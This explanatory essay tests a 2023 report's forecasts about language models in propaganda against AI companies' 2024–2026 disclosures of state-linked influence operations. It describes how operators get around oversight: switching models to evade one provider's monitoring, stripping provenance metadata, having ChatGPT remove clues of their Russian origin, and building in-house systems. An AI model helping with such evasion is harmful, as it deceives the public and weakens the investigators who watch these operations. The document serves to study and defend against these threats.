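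Limits on data and chips would act earlier still. Farooq (2024), in *Content Warfare*, quoted the report's line about silver bullets and then recommended four of its construction measures, including government restrictions on data collection and controls on AI hardware. The report itself raises fair objections to such limits. Badly designed privacy rules could hinder the researchers who track influence operations more than the people who run them. It cites an estimate that less than 0.5% of the world's cloud computing could train a model 200 times larger than the largest then in existence. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a customer is training a language model or simulating the climate. Governments, which are often the most effective propagandists, are also the best placed to get around the controls.

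### Provenance, platforms and proof of personhood

Provenance standards record where content came from, so that nobody has to guess. Under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, a camera, editing program or AI service attaches to each file a signed record of how and when it was created and what edits followed. Goldstein and colleagues thought this was promising for files but of little use for text, because anyone can copy a paragraph without its record. Keeping the record attached to copied text might require changing the basic protocols of the web.

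Companies have since widely adopted the C2PA standard for images, and InfoQ (2026) describes providers of AI images, audio and video converging on it. OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its images in 2024. In July 2025, a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) called this metadata trivial to remove and listed some companies for which it could find no watermarking. In 2026, OpenAI added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that is more likely to survive a screenshot (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). It also opened a public page that checks images, and later audio, but not text, which was the only medium the 2023 report covered.

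For text, Goldstein and colleagues put more hope in cooperation between AI companies and platforms. An AI company could store what its model writes, and a platform that suspected a group of accounts could ask whether the model had written their posts. A match might lead investigators to other fake accounts run by the same user. An operator can defeat exact matching by changing a few words, so the method works best across many posts.

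The new text watermarks do not yet do this job. The one in Claude's text contains no information about the user, and its key can't detect text from other companies' models, so a platform would need a detector from each developer. OpenAI opens its text detector to approved research and academic institutions and similar bodies, and a social media company does not fit that description. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it would soon offer a detection service. The Regulatory Review reported that members of Congress were still writing to platforms in October 2025 to ask how common bots were and how the companies worked with federal agencies. EU law already requires large platforms to assess such risks every year and to give vetted researchers access to their data.

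Platforms could also require proof of personhood, such as a live video at sign-up or occasional tests before posting. This checks for a person rather than for machine-written text, so it would disrupt accounts that software runs on its own, but not a worker who pastes in a model's text. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a group like the Internet Research Agency could buy SIM cards and hire people to pass the tests, and that accounts which passed might then look more trustworthy.

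This would harm people with good reasons to stay anonymous. The Regulatory Review notes that the First Amendment gives anonymous political speech broad protection and that courts have been skeptical of disclosure rules that discourage speech. California and several other states require only that automated accounts disclose that they are automated. A Justice Department task force set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws threatens even those requirements.

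### Preparing the audience

Teaching people to judge what they read has an advantage over every measure discussed so far, because it works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Goldstein and colleagues found some evidence that it helps. In a 2020 study they cite, a media literacy program made people in the United States and India better at telling mainstream news from false news. But the studies they cite date from 2012 to 2021, before most people had encountered fluent machine-written text. Some programs teach people to spot fake accounts by their repetitiveness or lack of personal detail, faults that a language model can avoid. Lessons in checking claims should stay useful for longer, though they do less against operations that merely crowd out the news.

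Warnings about AI in particular could backfire. Someone who learns that any account might be a bot can use this to dismiss whatever they disagree with, and propagandists often want people to trust true information less. Labels also have uneven effects. In an experiment with profiles of Airbnb hosts, people trusted profiles labeled as AI-written as much as human ones, but when they were told that the set was mixed, they trusted the ones they believed to be AI-written less.

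The report was more positive about AI tools that help readers, for example by finding the background to a claim or explaining the flaws in an argument written to exploit their biases. The risks are that the tools could be biased, that people could choose ones that confirm their views, and that platforms could block outside tools or use their own as an excuse for doing nothing else. OpenAI's public checker is much more limited. It can show that an image probably came from an OpenAI tool, but OpenAI warns that this does not establish whether the image is accurate, and that finding no signal does not rule out AI.

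Goldstein and colleagues argue that measures against the supply of propaganda can only partly succeed while people still want it. True information is at a disadvantage because checking facts is often boring and correcting a friend can be awkward, while sharing a false story can be entertaining and win approval from one's own side.

### Deterring the propagandist

The pipeline begins with someone who has already decided to run an operation. Goldstein and colleagues explicitly leave out ways to change that decision, such as threats of retaliation, and ways to repair the harm after people believe a false story.

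The United States has tried prosecuting operators and disrupting their networks. In July 2024 the Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed network on X whose AI-generated personas included two supposed Americans, "Sue Williamson" and "Ricardo Abbott". Prosecutors have relied on laws about emergency economic powers, money laundering and foreign-agent registration, none of which were written for AI. The Regulatory Review calls this reactive, case-by-case enforcement that leaves most of the infrastructure in place. American indictments also pose little threat to operators who work for a foreign government and never leave its territory.

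## What AI companies found from 2024 to 2026

When Goldstein and colleagues published their report, outsiders could suspect that governments were using language models for covert propaganda but could rarely prove it. Renée DiResta's team at Stanford had noticed Twitter accounts that seemed to use AI to reply to people. DiResta explained in *The AI propaganda bots are here* in June 2024 that the team could not tell whether a state had produced a particular post, so the users might have been mostly spammers. AI companies are better placed to identify these operations because they can see the prompts. OpenAI published its first account of influence operations that used its models in May 2024, and Anthropic has since published its own cases.

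### The report's influence on later work

The most direct use of the report has been to test its forecasts. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the research company Graphika, listed the report's forecasts about actors, behaviors and content and compared them with real campaigns. The 2023 cost analysis also cites the report, but Musser helped write both. Goldstein and DiResta, who also helped write the report, responded to OpenAI's first cases in *Propagandists are using AI too* (2024), published in *MIT Technology Review*.

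The report's influence on OpenAI's documents is harder to establish. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published two months later, lists influence operations among the model's risks. Testers judged that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. But outside experts had begun testing the model in August 2022, five months before the report, and CSET's work on GPT-3 had already given OpenAI a reason to examine this risk.

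OpenAI's threat reports, its published accounts of misuse and bans, now rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the 2023 report also cites. The investigator Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 to compare how far such operations spread. Nimmo, who had led investigations at Graphika and threat intelligence at Meta, is a principal investigator at OpenAI, according to the company's *Event Replay* (2025). His job there explains OpenAI's choice of scale better than the 2023 report's citation does.

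The Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the three institutions behind the report, has largely left the field. In June 2024, the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling the observatory, which had faced lawsuits and a congressional investigation from conservatives who accused it of aiding censorship. Stanford did not renew DiResta's contract, but it denied that it was closing the observatory and said some of the work, including on child safety, would continue. DiResta had moved to Georgetown by October 2025, when Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) discussed Chinese influence operations in *Scaling Laws*. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) noted that the US government was also cutting back its efforts to expose such campaigns. The public therefore came to depend more on what companies chose to disclose.

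### The first cases and the Breakout Scale

OpenAI's first disclosure about state-linked users, in February 2024, concerned hackers. At the end of May, the company disclosed five influence operations. Two came from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The operators had generated comments in several languages and turned news articles into Facebook posts, much as Goldstein and colleagues had expected.

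The operators had also used the models for routine tasks. Spamouflage, a Chinese network that Graphika has tracked since 2019, used them to debug code and summarize the mood of large numbers of social media posts (Defense One, 2024). The 2023 report's seven forecasts are mostly about text that an audience will read, with little about a propagandist's other work.

None of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories:

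| Category | How far the operation has spread | Examples from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Most operations are in Category 1 or 2 |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | Iranian social media comments, October 2026 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | A fake Israeli think tank, August 2026 (lower end) |
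| 4 | Media beyond social networks, such as news outlets | Iranian articles, October 2026 |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people respond to it or repeat it | A Russian operation in Latin America, October 2026 |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None by October 2026 |

The scale ranks operations by the kinds of places their content reaches, not by how many people saw it or whether anyone believed it. An operation can score a 4 with an article in an obscure news outlet, while one whose YouTube channels have millions of views stays at 2 or below if nobody carries its videos elsewhere.

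DiResta took particular interest in STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm that both OpenAI and Meta had caught. The New York Times found that an Israeli ministry had ordered the firm's $2 million operation, which targeted members of the US Congress with comments from fake accounts. Real people mostly ignored the comments. In another of OpenAI's cases, the intended audience mocked the posts for being AI-generated. The 2023 report predicted that automation would give hired firms an advantage, but DiResta thought STOIC was not especially good at any part of its work.

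Goldstein and DiResta also wrote in their essay that most of the campaigns had achieved little. They wanted other AI companies to follow OpenAI in reporting such cases and sharing data. By the end of 2024, a year with a record number of elections, Meta had concluded that AI's effect on those elections was "modest and limited in scope".

### More output, mostly of low quality

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between its first public report and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). These include networks of hackers and scammers as well as propagandists.

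Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's study, published the following month, comes closest to auditing the 2023 forecasts. They agreed that AI had made campaigns faster and larger. CopyCop, a Russian operation that uses language models to rewrite and translate news articles, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, had produced over 4,500 videos by 2023. This fits Wack and colleagues' finding that DC Weekly's daily output more than doubled after the site adopted AI. Their finding is still the best before-and-after measurement of a real campaign.

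They found that the research community's expectations about quality had been "largely overstated". CopyCop's sites carried nearly identical headlines and sometimes published the operators' instructions to the model by mistake. A Chinese network that Graphika named Falsos Amigos used AI to summarize and translate articles from the state broadcaster CGTN and hide their source, but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures. Spamouflage still flooded platforms with identical posts. Goldstein and colleagues had expected such copypasta to disappear, and models had made that possible, but many operators did not use them to vary their posts.

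Engagement with these campaigns was generally low, although the numbers are hard to interpret. Shadow Play's channels had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, yet Sadek and Fulde-Hardy saw little sign of a real following. They also say CopyCop's posts got minimal engagement, but the French agency that monitors foreign interference reported that the operation had become highly visible.

The evidence for the forecast about hired firms is better. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that ran over 100 fake personas for several clients and used Claude to decide when each one should like, share or comment on a post. The model directed the accounts as well as writing for them, which goes beyond most of what Goldstein and colleagues described. The evidence is weaker for the forecast that many new kinds of propagandist would appear. Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitates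 Western news sites, and Spamouflage both began before ChatGPT existed.

### China, Japan and a fake think tank, February to August 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan what NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) calls a smear campaign against Japan's first female prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the operator also used other AI models. OpenAI's report on the case, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), says that operators commonly use several models. Musser's cost model predicts that monitoring one model is less effective when operators can use others.

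In June 2026, OpenAI disclosed two small Chinese campaigns. "Data Center Bandwagon" posted comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. "Tech and Tariffs" criticized US tariffs, and its operators told ChatGPT to leave China's leader Xi Jinping out of the content and mention only President Trump. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators also had ChatGPT write code to log in to accounts automatically, and posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States.

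OpenAI had a stake in this case because it needs data centers and because accounts connected to the second campaign had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Many Americans oppose data centers independently of any Chinese influence, and a company could be tempted to make their opposition look foreign. At an event that month, OpenAI's investigators stressed that they look for deception and hidden coordination and do not try to suppress legitimate debate.

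In August, OpenAI exposed a more elaborate operation, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. People in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told the model to remove any clue that they were Russian.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that none of the articles on the institute's website came from its models. The operators had copied 34 of a sample of 36 articles from elsewhere, sometimes crediting the wrong author. A paper on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. Other articles read like machine translation. One called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", from the Russian word for traffic light.

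Goldstein and colleagues thought that language models would remove the need for plagiarism. These operators had a capable model and plagiarized anyway, perhaps because real scholarship gave the site an authority that newly generated text could not. Most of the social media posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

### The operations rated 5 and 4

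On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described the first operation the company had placed in Category 5. OpenAI named it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, a fake persona through which Russian operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Its researchers in Latin America apparently did not know they worked for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center, many of them original research.

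The operators also used ChatGPT to write some of their fake leaked documents and the scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence* (Johnson, 2026) lists the denial among several official responses and fact-checks.

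That same month, by their own account, the operators emailed schools in Peru in the name of Lima's education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist over whom Ukrainians and Poles are divided. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Under the scale's definitions, a response from such a politician points to Category 5. If the schools did hold the events, that might count as the concrete action that defines Category 6. But the main evidence that they did is the operators' own reports, and in some of those the operators took credit for events that had happened without them.

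The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write those internal reports for an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content. Goldstein and colleagues had argued that models could replace hired writers, who put an operation at risk of exposure. Dark Clark's operators accepted that risk. Real researchers probably helped the center look genuine in a way that generated articles could not.

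Anthropic found propagandists doing similar desk work. According to *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), Anthropic's September 2026 report includes Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. The report also covers a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude more predictably, to produce articles.

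The Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed alongside Dark Clark came much closer to the 2023 forecasts. Its operators wrote about the conflict between the United States and Iran under seven fake bylines, used ChatGPT to polish long articles in English, and had it draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. This is narrative laundering, and ChatGPT helped outsiders produce copy that editors would accept, as Goldstein and colleagues had said a language model could.

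The articles reached Category 4 because they appeared in real outlets. The outlets were small or medium-sized, although one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, and the articles often drew few comments. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which reached only Category 2. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm.

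### The objection that distribution is the bottleneck

DiResta's comments on STOIC contain the main objection to the 2023 forecasts. Language models make content cheaper to create, but a campaign has little effect unless real people like the content and share it. If writing was never the hard part, cheaper writing mostly produces more posts that few people read. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy mention that some researchers want to add a D for distribution to the ABC framework.

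OpenAI's record supports this view. Of the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed by October 2026, those that got their content into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Dark Clark, which used forged recordings, a fake official email and paid staff, reached furthest. OpenAI wrote that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

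The Iranian articles complicate the argument because editors control access to the audience, and good English helps persuade them to publish. Better writing therefore helps that kind of operation get distribution. It is unknown how much ChatGPT contributed, because the same people might have placed many of the articles without it. Their fluent comments on social media, where anyone can post, attracted hardly any attention.

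The objection is also weaker for one-to-one conversations, the use of AI with the strongest experimental results, because a chatbot that approaches people directly needs them to reply but not to share anything. STOIC, the Burke Institute and the October operations all worked mainly through posts, articles and forgeries, so their results provide little evidence about persuasion through conversation.

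In June 2024, DiResta wrote that the first confirmed uses of AI had not been effective. In an October 2026 article, published three days before OpenAI disclosed Dark Clark, DiResta accepted that generative AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but still treated their effect on public opinion as an open question. Dark Clark does not settle that question, because an official denial shows that a story reached people in authority but does not show that the public believed it.

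### What the companies cannot see

OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models. In 2024 it disrupted an operation it called "A2Z", and in 2025 Anthropic exposed another operation by the same actor. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings. In July 2026, investigators found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations, had been paying for ChatGPT and Claude. Dark Clark's operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for activities previously linked to it, such as a made-up story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organization ran Dark Clark and Politology.

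This makes it risky to conclude that Dark Clark used AI mainly for paperwork. Its operators could have written their propaganda with another company's model or an open-weight model on their own computers, and OpenAI would still have seen the same internal reports.

The companies also report only the operations they catch, and careless operators are easier to catch. That probably explains some of the poor quality that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe, because they studied campaigns that someone had already exposed. Even the DC Weekly study depended on a mistake by the site's operators. But a company may prefer to publish its most striking cases, which would make operations look more sophisticated than they usually are.

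OpenAI's investigators now use the company's own AI agents to find suspicious patterns, so the first Category 5 rating could reflect better detection, a more capable adversary or chance. One case in 30 is too few to tell which. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence, because OpenAI did not name the outlets that published the Iranian articles.

Using a monitored model can also expose an operation. OpenAI began its investigation of the Burke Institute with some AI-generated posts, which led it to the website, the index and a dozen Telegram channels. In the Dark Clark case, details about wages, hiring and firing in the internal reports helped convince OpenAI that the Russians controlled the center. Goldstein and colleagues had treated monitoring mainly as a way to cut propagandists off, but it has also let investigators see internal documents that platforms rarely see.

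A company that builds its own system avoids that exposure. Documents leaked in 2025 from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, describe AI that collects data on people, profiles them and writes messages tailored to each one. This is close to the personalized propaganda that Goldstein and colleagues imagined. According to Axios, the documents suggest that GoLaxy was building influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A consulting firm alleges that the company has links to the Chinese military. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign like the one described. GoLaxy may have oversold its product, or investigators may not have found the campaign yet.
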